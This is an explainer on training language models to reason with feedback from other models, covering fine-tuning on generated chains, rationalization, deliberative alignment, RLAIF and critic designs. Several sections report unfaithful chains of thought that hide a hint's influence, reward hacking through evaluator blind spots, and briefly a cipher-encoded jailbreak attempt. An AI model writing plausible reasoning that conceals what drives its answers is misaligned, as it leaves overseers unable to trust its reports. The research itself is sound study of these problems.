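# Training language models to reason with feedback from other models, and how that feedback can mislead

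## What a good chain of reasoning is, and why answers alone do not teach it

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It can answer a hard question immediately, or it can write out intermediate steps first. Those steps are called its chain of thought, or chain for short. Models usually answer arithmetic, logic and similar problems better with a chain than without one, and a reader can inspect the chain. For these reasons, developers now train models to write chains instead of relying on prompting alone.

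*Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training language models to reason, divides this training into two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with worked solutions and adjust the model's parameters until it reproduces the solutions token by token, usually with the chain of reasoning first and the answer last. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own attempts. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the update makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule, a person, or a critic, which is a language model that reads the policy's output and returns a score, a preference between outputs or a written critique. Training on a model's judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

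Models can supply the material for both stages. A capable model writes step-by-step solutions to a large set of questions, and the developers fine-tune the policy on them so that it starts out with a passable way of reasoning. The policy then writes several chains of its own for each new question, and the critic judges them. An algorithm such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the judgements to update the policy's parameters, and the developers can repeat the cycle with the updated policy. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs along these lines. They began with a model already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code, and used a proof-checking model's score as the reward.

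### What a reward for right answers leaves out

A much simpler reward exists. For a question x and an output y, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as

R(x, y) = 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has to read the chain of reasoning, because the verifier can compare two numbers in mathematics or run a set of tests in programming. Shao and colleagues report that this kind of training took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores on answer-based mathematics competitions within a year.

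Many tasks, however, have no final answer to check. In a proof, the conclusion is known in advance, so the examiner can only grade the derivation. Skill at reaching the right number also does not reliably carry over to proofs. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept faulty ones.

Even when a problem has a known answer, a wrong argument can reach it. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had every step judged separately. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Grading only the final answer would have rewarded the 18.2% of steps in right-answer solutions that were wrong, and penalised the 49.9% of steps in wrong-answer solutions that were right. Wrong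 steps are much more common in right-answer solutions to harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to the easiest problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

Such errors can survive training on answer correctness. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, examined a model of 1.5 billion parameters after training on answer correctness and output format. Annotators who did not know which model had written which chain read its solutions to 100 problems that it had answered correctly. They found unresolved errors or too little support for the answer in 32 of them. The model is tiny by current standards, so the figure is poor evidence of how common these flaws are in larger models.

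Training on answers can also make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, rewarding only right answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. But when they counted only the right answers that a judge model found the chain supported, accuracy barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one of their examples, the chain derives X = −11 but the final answer is 10, which earns the full reward because 10 is right. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) attributes a similar result to the same cause, that an answer-only reward is the same whether the rationale supports the answer or contradicts it. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's rationales, which matched their answers by construction, produced consistency about 7 percentage points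 higher.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that outcome rewards nevertheless favour sound chains on average, even though nobody reads the chains. Suppose that, for a given question, a sound chain ends in the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with a lower probability β. If a share p of the policy's chains is sound, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The expected reward for a sound chain is then (1 − p)(α − β) above the average, and for an unsound chain it is p(α − β) below. Over many samples, an update that reinforces above-average outputs will therefore make sound chains more common. Their measurements on a 32-billion-parameter model support this. After training with outcome rewards, the model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer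 and a sound chain, at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024.

This is a good argument, but the pull is only as strong as the gap between α and β. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right about half the time, which keeps β high. The result also holds only on average, and an unsound chain that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward. This helps explain why flawed chains like those in Son and colleagues' audit persist.

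A process reward addresses this by scoring the steps and adding up the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that feedback on steps is denser but harder to collect, and easier for the policy to exploit if developers specify it badly. Developers also have to decide what makes a chain good.

### Four properties and one lease

Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, and a tenant who gave notice on 10 May asks whether they may leave on 1 July. Sixty days from 10 May is 9 July, so the right answer is no. A model answers the question in four separate runs.

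In chain A, the model cites the 60 days, counts to 9 July and answers no. In chain B, it cites a 90-day rule that appears nowhere in the lease, counts to 8 August and also answers no. In chain C, it cites the 60 days, counts to 9 July and answers yes. Chain D is identical to chain A, but the prompt contained a hint that the answer was no, and that hint determined the answer regardless of what the chain said.

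Here, a chain is correct if its final answer is right, and only chain C is incorrect. A chain is consistent if its steps agree with one another and lead to the stated answer. Chain C is also inconsistent, because an earliest date of 9 July cannot support a departure on 1 July. A mistake in counting the days would also make a chain inconsistent. A chain is grounded if the document, image or facts supplied support its claims. Chain B is ungrounded because it invents a rule, although everything after that follows logically.

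Faithfulness means that the chain reflects what produced the answer, so that changing a decisive step would change the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, turn this into a practical test: alter a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer moves. If someone replaces 60 days with 30 in the chain and lets the model continue, the notice runs out on 9 June and the tenant may leave on 1 July. In the run that produced chain A, the answer changes to yes. In the run that produced chain D, it stays no. (Real cases are messier. A model may look back at the lease, notice the false figure and repair it, in which case the answer stays put for a respectable reason.)

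| Chain | Argument | Answer | Correct | Consistent | Grounded | Faithful | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 days, so 9 July | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | Invented 90 days, so 8 August | No | Yes | Yes | No | Open | 1 |
| C | 60 days, so 9 July | Yes | No | No | Yes | Open | 0 |
| D | Same words as A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

The description of chains B and C does not settle whether they are faithful. Chain B may well be faithful. If the model really did work from an imaginary 90-day rule, the chain accurately reports a bad argument. Nwadike and colleagues likewise distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is the soundness of the steps themselves.

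These terms have other senses in the literature. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found the terminology highly unstandardised. They split consistency, as defined here, into validity (whether a step is free of errors) and coherence (whether earlier steps have introduced everything the step uses). They also report that "faithfulness" most often means agreement with the source and the earlier steps, which combines groundedness and consistency. Xie and colleagues' "Faithful Reasoning Rate", for example, counts solutions with a right answer and no wrong step. Chain D would pass that test, but it fails in the sense of faithfulness used here, which Lee and Hockenmaier record as the competing one.

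### Identical texts must receive identical scores

A critic that scores only the text receives the question, the lease, the chain and the answer. These are all identical for chains A and D, so a deterministic critic gives both the same score. A critic with some randomness may give different marks on two readings, but the distribution of marks is the same for both chains. Such scores cannot separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning here, even if the critic is more capable.

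Most weaknesses of critics are milder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence classes" for different behaviours that an evaluator scores the same, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. A better evaluator could tell those two apart because their texts differ, but it could not tell chain A from chain D, because their texts are the same.

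Showing the critic the full prompt, including the hint, helps somewhat because it reveals that the model may have relied on the hint. But the critic still can't tell whether it did, since a model that read the hint, ignored it and worked through the lease could write exactly the same chain, and that chain would be faithful.

A better reply is that a score might track faithfulness loosely across many different texts, even if it fails on identical ones. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They found that chains with more influence on the answer, and more use to an outside checker, tended to contain more concrete steps and calculations. Such a correlation could help someone sort chains, but it is much less safe as a reward, because a policy can write concrete steps whether or not its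 answer depends on them and be rewarded either way. Yu and colleagues also describe chains that, like chain D, a third party can easily check but that have no causal link to the answer.

Before chains of thought were in wide use, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argued that people's judgements of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. A critic model that sees only the text has much the same limitation. Telling chain A from chain D takes evidence from outside the text, so some researchers base rewards on what happens to the answer when they edit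 the chain.

### Early evidence of unfaithful chains

Researchers found cases like chain D early on. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biases in prompts, for example by arranging the sample answers in a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The biases systematically influenced models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains did not mention them.

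Young's own study applied the idea to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the chain acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the lowest-scoring model and 89.9% for the highest. These percentages depend on how the chains are classified. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and found overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Even at the highest rate, more than one chain in six did not acknowledge the hint.

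*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model used. The hint may influence which steps the model writes, and the answer may then depend on those steps.

Altering the chain is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short after each sentence and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer. On three sets of science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. They also planted mistakes in chains. In one algebra problem they changed a figure of 24% to 20%. The model followed the false figure to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and then picked 4.67%, when the right answer was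 7.2%. In that run the model's answer depended on the chain, as in chain A.

Lanham and colleagues also concluded that larger models produce less faithful chains on most tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests on a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, saw similar trends in some other model families. But once they corrected for models' tendency to pick certain answer letters, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). A strong model may be able to answer correctly without a chain, in which case an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the chain is unfaithful.

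Answer-only training does not reliably make answers depend on chains. Yu and colleagues truncated chains at every token and measured how far the model's probability for its final answer differed from its value with the full chain, both before and after training a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. The average difference fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, where zero means the chain makes no difference. On the tasks where the chains ended up with little influence and little use to a checker, training the model to answer without any chain worked about as well. Wen and colleagues' own formula explains this. When the answer does not depend on the chain, sound and unsound chains come with right answers equally often, so α equals β and a reward for right answers does not favor sound chains.

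## The first stage: fine-tuning on generated reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a set of questions x, each with a chain r and an answer y. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the training loss for such data as the average of −log π(y, r | x), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to a text. The loss splits into two parts:

−log π(y, r | x) = −log π(r | x) − log π(y | x, r).

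The first part of the loss falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the chain, and the second falls as it gets better at producing the answer given the question and the chain. Neither part depends on whether the chain is true, and the second falls just as well if the policy works out the answer from the question and ignores the chain.

The source of the chains therefore heavily affects what the policy learns. Developers can sample chains from a stronger model, keep only those that reach the right answer, give a model the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there, or show the model a text of rules and later remove it. They often combine these methods.

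### Copying a stronger model

The simplest method is to give the questions to a capable model, the teacher, and record what it writes. From training on this output, the policy (usually called the student in this setting) learns the format of a reasoning chain and common techniques such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, because the loss is computed the same way for wrong steps as for right ones.

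The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, found that QwQ-32B taught students better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on code, mathematics and science questions. Students trained on science questions averaged 39.1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 35.9 with DeepSeek-R1. However, a weak teacher can harm its student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on safety reasoning written by a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the larger model's performance on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by 48% to 57%.

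### Keeping the chains that reach the right answer

One safeguard is to discard any chain that ends in a wrong answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a training loop on this idea. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write chains for a large set of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the chains that ended in the right answer, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the cycle until accuracy levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the model reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone.

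Zelikman and colleagues point out that this filter approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of

1(ŷ = y) ∇ log π(ŷ, r̂ | x),

where r̂ and ŷ are the model's own chain and answer, and 1(ŷ = y) is the outcome reward. Wrong-answer chains drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of the training set. The filter therefore shares the weakness of outcome rewards: in the lease example it would keep chain B, with its invented 90-day rule.

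On a five-option question, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, and crude cues such as similarity of meaning raise this to about 30%, so many poor chains of reasoning are kept. In one example from *STaR*, the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. The model's only reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs, but it chose the right answer, "tree". The researchers also tried sampling with more randomness to collect more right answers, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic problems the written working turned into nonsense.

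There is little evidence that stricter filtering helps. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared two training sets for questions about dates, one with every chain that reached the right answer and one with only the chains that people had judged sound. Students trained on the larger, less strictly filtered set did 5% to 11% better. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected chains gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition, while training on only the 421 chains with right answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap amounts to two problems, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. But *OpenThoughts* also found that training without a filter worked about as well as using its best filter, or better, in all three of its subjects.

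*Hint Tuning* offers a plausible reason. Chains with wrong answers come mostly from hard problems and tend to be long and exploratory, so filtering them out removes much of the material on how to approach a hard problem. However, these comparisons all measure only the student's final answers, so they don't show whether its chains are sound.

Developers can also filter by other criteria. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, includes one filter that keeps the questions the student gets wrong and another that uses a separate model to judge each chain's coherence, correctness and clarity. With the second filter, a critic already shapes the policy in the first stage by helping to select its training examples.

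### Writing the chain backwards from the answer

Keeping only the chains that reach the right answer leaves no training examples for questions the model cannot solve. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a step they called rationalization. They gave the model the right answer, asked it for a chain in the usual style, and then deleted the hint from the training prompt, so that the model appeared to have found the argument unaided. In their notation, where x is the question, y the answer and r the chain, the chains now come from p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | x).

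Rationalization let the model train on harder questions. After one round of training, accuracy on two-digit addition went from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, the final score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% that others got by fine-tuning a model 30 times larger on answers alone. Rationalization made little difference on school mathematics problems (10.1% without it and 10.7% with it).

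The reasoning chains were less impressive. In many of them, the model stated that the answer must have some property, asserted that the correct option had it, and concluded that this option was the answer. Because the model had previously got these questions wrong, the researchers thought this looked more like filling in a template than reasoning. In a variant that left hints in some training examples, the model learned to follow the hint regardless of its reasoning. For example, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station".

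Chains of this kind are normally consistent with their answers because the model writes them to reach an answer it has been given. If someone tells a model that the tenant in the lease example may not leave on 1 July and asks for the reasoning, the model may write chain A or chain B, and either will end in "no". If asked to justify "yes", the model could invent a 30-day rule and write an equally consistent chain.

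Faithfulness depends on how the student later reaches its own answers. In the training set, the question and the chain always point to the same answer. The student never sees the same question with an altered chain and a correspondingly altered answer. If it can already answer a question directly, using the chain and ignoring it give the same loss. If it can't, relying on the chain lowers the loss, so this training may create some dependence on the chain but doesn't guarantee it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that a model could settle on an answer at once and then write a rationale to justify it.

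Reasoning generated with the answer in the prompt can still refer to that answer after it is removed from the prompt. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 medical cases with their confirmed diagnoses and had it explain each one. They instructed it to save the diagnosis for the end, but its reasoning included remarks such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". A 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on this reasoning without the diagnosis in its prompts, learned to produce similar remarks. On 2,000 new cases, 33.9% of its responses stated a "ground truth", and 89.1% of those named the wrong disease.

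The student correctly diagnosed 20.5% of the cases in which it made no such announcement and under 3% of those in which it announced a wrong disease. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how difficult the cases were. When Singh and colleagues deleted the telltale phrases from the training chains and trained a second student, accuracy on the wrongly announced cases rose by only 8 percentage points, and accuracy over all cases rose from 17.2% to 19.6%. The deletion also did not change the rest of each chain, which the teacher had written to fit the diagnosis.

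A subtler effect of showing a model the solution is that its reasoning sounds more confident. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without a correct solution in its prompt. On a set of 100 problems, words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" appeared about 183 times per response without the solution and 9 times with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 responses with correct final answers, written either with or without the solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on responses written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on those written with it.

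Kim and colleagues conclude that the guided chains taught the model to sound certain, when that certainty came from information the model would not have when solving new problems. The guided responses were also much shorter (roughly 2,000 tokens against 12,000), so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing out less working. Either way, training on 800 chains with correct answers cut the model's score by more than half.

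### What backward-written rationales did for judgements of images

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, cited in the previous section for its result on consistency, measured several properties of chains after this kind of training. The task is to decide whether an image persuasively conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home", with labels derived from people's ratings. Four teacher models received the image, the message and the correct label, and explained the label. Depending on the instructions, an explanation covered the whole scene or single details, and some had to include evidence against the label. Each teacher produced roughly 5,700 usable rationales from about 820 labelled examples. A smaller student from the same model family then learned to write the rationale and the decision from the image and message alone.

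The study compared these students with untrained ones and with students trained by GRPO. The GRPO training rewarded right answers and computed updates only on the answer itself. To measure consistency, GPT-5 judged whether each rationale supported the decision. To measure groundedness, GPT-6 Astra checked the rationale's claims against the image. To measure sensitivity, the study used an image editor to weaken the evidence that the rationale cited, and recorded how often the student's confidence in its original decision fell.

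| Average over four students | Untrained | Answer-only GRPO | Fine-tuned on teacher rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Groundedness | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Sensitivity | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Consistency rose about 9 points over the untrained students and 7 over answer-only GRPO, as one would expect given that samples of the training rationales scored between 98% and 100% on the same measure. Groundedness also improved a good deal, but the training rationales scored only 80% to 86% on it, and the students ended up near the bottom of that range. The groundedness figures are less certain than the consistency ones. GPT-5's consistency judgements almost always matched people's, but agreement on groundedness was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and GPT-6 Astra more often rejected rationales that people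 accepted.

Sensitivity, by contrast, fell from an average of 75% in the untrained students to 66% in the fine-tuned ones, and it fell in three of the four model families. The fine-tuned students' score is still well above the background level of 49%, which is how often visible edits unrelated to persuasiveness lowered the students' confidence. The study suggests that teachers required to list varied evidence also list details that matter little to the decision, and that students learn to cite those too. Sensitivity is the closest of the three measures to faithfulness, but it still falls short because the test changes the image and not the rationale, so a student could pass by reacting to the image while ignoring its own text.

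Training on rationales didn't make the students' decisions much more accurate either. Students trained on labels alone were about as accurate in three of the four families and less accurate in the fourth (72.1% against 75.7%). When the fine-tuned students decided wrongly, 74% to 81% of their rationales were still grounded and consistent, so a reader would find no fault in them and would accept the wrong decision.

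The researchers considered whether the teachers were merely justifying labels after the fact. They had the teachers write rationales without seeing the label. When a teacher reached the right decision unaided, its rationale was very similar in meaning to the one it wrote with the label. This check leaves out the cases a teacher would have got wrong, where seeing the label matters most, so the study does not rule out after-the-fact justification.

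### Deliberative alignment: showing the rules, then removing them

The hidden information can also be a set of rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to apply its safety policies. The method uses both stages of the two-stage procedure.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each user request, it put the policy text for the request's safety category in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message). The model, rather than a person, then wrote a chain of thought that cited the policy and applied it to the request, followed by an answer. A reward model, also given the policy text, scored the results, and OpenAI used the scores to filter them.

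Next, OpenAI deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The chains still referred to the policies, so the model had to learn both what the policies contained and how to reason about them in order to reproduce the chains. In the second stage, the model was trained by reinforcement learning on further requests, with rewards from the same reward model, which was again given the policy text. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, adds that the reward model was given only the request and the final answer at this stage, so that training would not teach the model to conceal bad reasoning.

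OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, for a payment method that the police cannot trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notices the attempt to get around the policy, recalls the relevant rule and refuses. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and reported that o1 was better both at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and at answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called this good work for everyday safety, but noted that people had designed those jailbreaks against models that did not reason about policies.

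Deliberative alignment resembles rationalization, since both remove from the student's prompt something the generator could see. But a policy stays the same across requests, so the student can memorise and reuse it, whereas a diagnosis or the solution to a mathematics problem changes with every question, and the student has to do without it. Hidden rules are therefore much safer to train on than hidden answers, though they introduce a smaller error. The student reproduces the policy from memory, so it may get a rule wrong or keep applying one that the developer has since changed.

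Pathmanathan and Huang tested how well the approach works when the teacher and the student are different models. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. Larger teachers gave safer responses, but their students were not reliably safer. Many students also kept unsafe behavior from before the training, even after further reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, a student that had failed on a single try often answered safely more than half the time.

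The unsafe responses had internal representations closer to those of the original, untrained student, so Pathmanathan and Huang chose, from eight responses, the one least like the original model. This cut the success rate of attacks on three benchmarks by 28% to 35% after fine-tuning and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, with some loss of general ability. The results suggest that a student can learn to write policy reasoning while keeping part of its old behaviour. They do not establish that this happened with o1, because OpenAI trained a model that already reasoned well, whereas these students were small and had not been reasoning models beforehand.

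Thezvi's main worry is that a model judges outputs inside its own training loop, so a mistake in the initial set-up could become entrenched. The worry has some basis, because one reward model both selects the examples and rewards the later answers, and its blind spots affect both stages. OpenAI did compare the results with human evaluations outside the loop, which Thezvi grants would catch the faults that people can recognise. BlueDot Impact adds that if the selected chains do not reflect how the model reached its answers, developers can't be sure which behaviour they are reinforcing.

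### What imitation leaves untested

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote. When it later answers a question, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it miscounts the days in the lease on the first line, it may reach a point that no training chain covered. The loss doesn't measure how well the student recovers from such errors, because it is computed only on the teacher's chains. This is one reason losing words like "wait" and "check" could do so much harm, since they often mark where a model goes back over a step.

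Training on the student's own chains addresses this, but the result depends on the feedback. Kim and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes its own solution and a copy of the model that can see the correct solution supplies the target probabilities for every token. In chemistry, this method had raised scores quickly and shortened the responses. In mathematics, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the copy saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the exploratory reasoning. GRPO, which scored the same model's attempts by their results, raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%.

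## The critic: what it reads, what it returns and how often it is right

When a policy trains on chains it wrote itself, there is no teacher's text to compare them with, so developers use a critic's judgement instead. Every critic receives the question and at least one chain. Developers may also give it a source document, a second chain for comparison or a list of rules, and they can ask it for anything from a single number to a page of criticism.

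| Form of critic | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Question, one chain, grading instructions | One score, for example from 1 to 10 |
| Pairwise judge | Question, two chains | A preference, or a probability for each chain |
| Reward model | Question, one chain | One score, learned from many earlier preferences |
| Step-level critic | Question, a chain split into sentences or steps, often a source document | A score or label for each step |
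| Multidimensional critic | Question, chain, answer, any documents | Separate scores for several qualities |
| Critique writer | Any of the above | A written account of faults, then a score or verdict |

A general-purpose language model can fill most of these roles with only a change of prompt. A reward model takes more work, because developers first have to train it on a large set of preferences.

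### From a list of principles to a reward

The use of AI feedback as a reward goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's attempt to train an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. It replaced human labels of harmful responses with about ten plain-language principles and a few examples for the prompts.

In the supervised stage, a model responded to a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, criticised its response against one of the principles, and rewrote it. For instance, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then wrote a critique saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revised its response to advise against the idea. The researchers repeated the cycle with principles drawn at random and fine-tuned a model on the final revisions.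 Revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it was asked to revise directly.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better satisfied a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human preferences about helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. The project therefore already included a critique writer, a pairwise judge and a reward model. All three assessed responses to users, but the same methods also work on chains of reasoning.

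Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI feedback directly with human feedback. Their judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, read a text and two candidate responses, and they recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as its answer. Because the order of the candidates affected the judgement, especially in smaller models, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model r so that, for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

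exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

came close to the judge's probability for y₁. After this training, the reward model can score a single response without a second one beside it.

People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from a policy trained by fine-tuning alone in 71% of comparisons. The figure for the policy trained on human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On harmful requests, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% after fine-tuning alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

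They also tried skipping the reward model. A reward model learns from responses by the initial policy, so its scores become less reliable as training changes what the policy writes. In the direct variant, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), with i running from 1 to 10,

where P(i | y, x) is the probability that the judge gives to the rating i. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With a judge of the same size in both cases, people preferred the summaries from the direct variant 60% of the time. The drawback is that the judge has to run on every output throughout training.

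Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Human annotators agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time on the same dataset, but this comparison favors the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Asking the judge to reason before choosing usually helped a little. Bai and colleagues found that averaging over several rationales helped slightly more, but Lee and colleagues found that it lowered agreement.

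A critic doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. The smallest judge was only 62.7% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, but people still preferred summaries from the policy trained with it to those from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. Mistakes in different directions partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the AI judge as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, and warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns.

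### Separate scores, and a check that the chain leads to the answer

A single score does not tell developers what is wrong with a chain. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, split the judgement into three scores:

- Confidence comes from the policy's own token probabilities, averaged over the chain and summed over the answer.
- Relevance measures whether the chain fits the question, draws on any documents supplied and leads to the answer.
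- Coherence is the rating that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gives to the chain as a piece of text.

The relevance score includes a direct consistency check based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The chain serves as the premise and the answer as the conclusion. A working check would reject chain C in the lease example, whose answer contradicts the chain's own dates. The check is weak by itself, because a chain that asserts the answer in its last line entails that answer however bad the earlier lines are. To catch such chains, a critic has to check whether each step follows from what came before it.

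The researchers normalised the three scores and added them with weights of 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence, chosen by trying combinations on a validation set. They then tested whether the scores identified chains with right answers on RewardBench 2, a set of preference judgements. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a randomly chosen chain had the right answer 67.2% of the time. Choosing by confidence alone gave 65.4%, by relevance 72.3%, by coherence 78.55% and by the weighted sum 78.57%. For the other two models, the weighted sum came within 0.2 percentage points of coherence alone, so for this purpose confidence and relevance added very little to the coherence score from the general-purpose reward model.

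Separate scores made more difference in training. When Wang, Su and colleagues trained on one score at a time, performance rose on some tasks and fell on others, while the weighted sum brought more even gains. On 500 mathematics problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.4% after training on pairs of chains selected by the weighted sum, without regard to which answers were right. It rose to 43.4% after training on pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

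### Checking each claim against the source

To check groundedness, a critic reads both the source and the chain, splits the chain into steps or claims, and compares each with the source. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) gives a workable rule: a step passes if every claim it introduces is supported by the source or follows validly from it, for example by combining facts from two passages. Failures include inventing a fact, attaching a real fact to the wrong person and stating that the source lacks something it contains.

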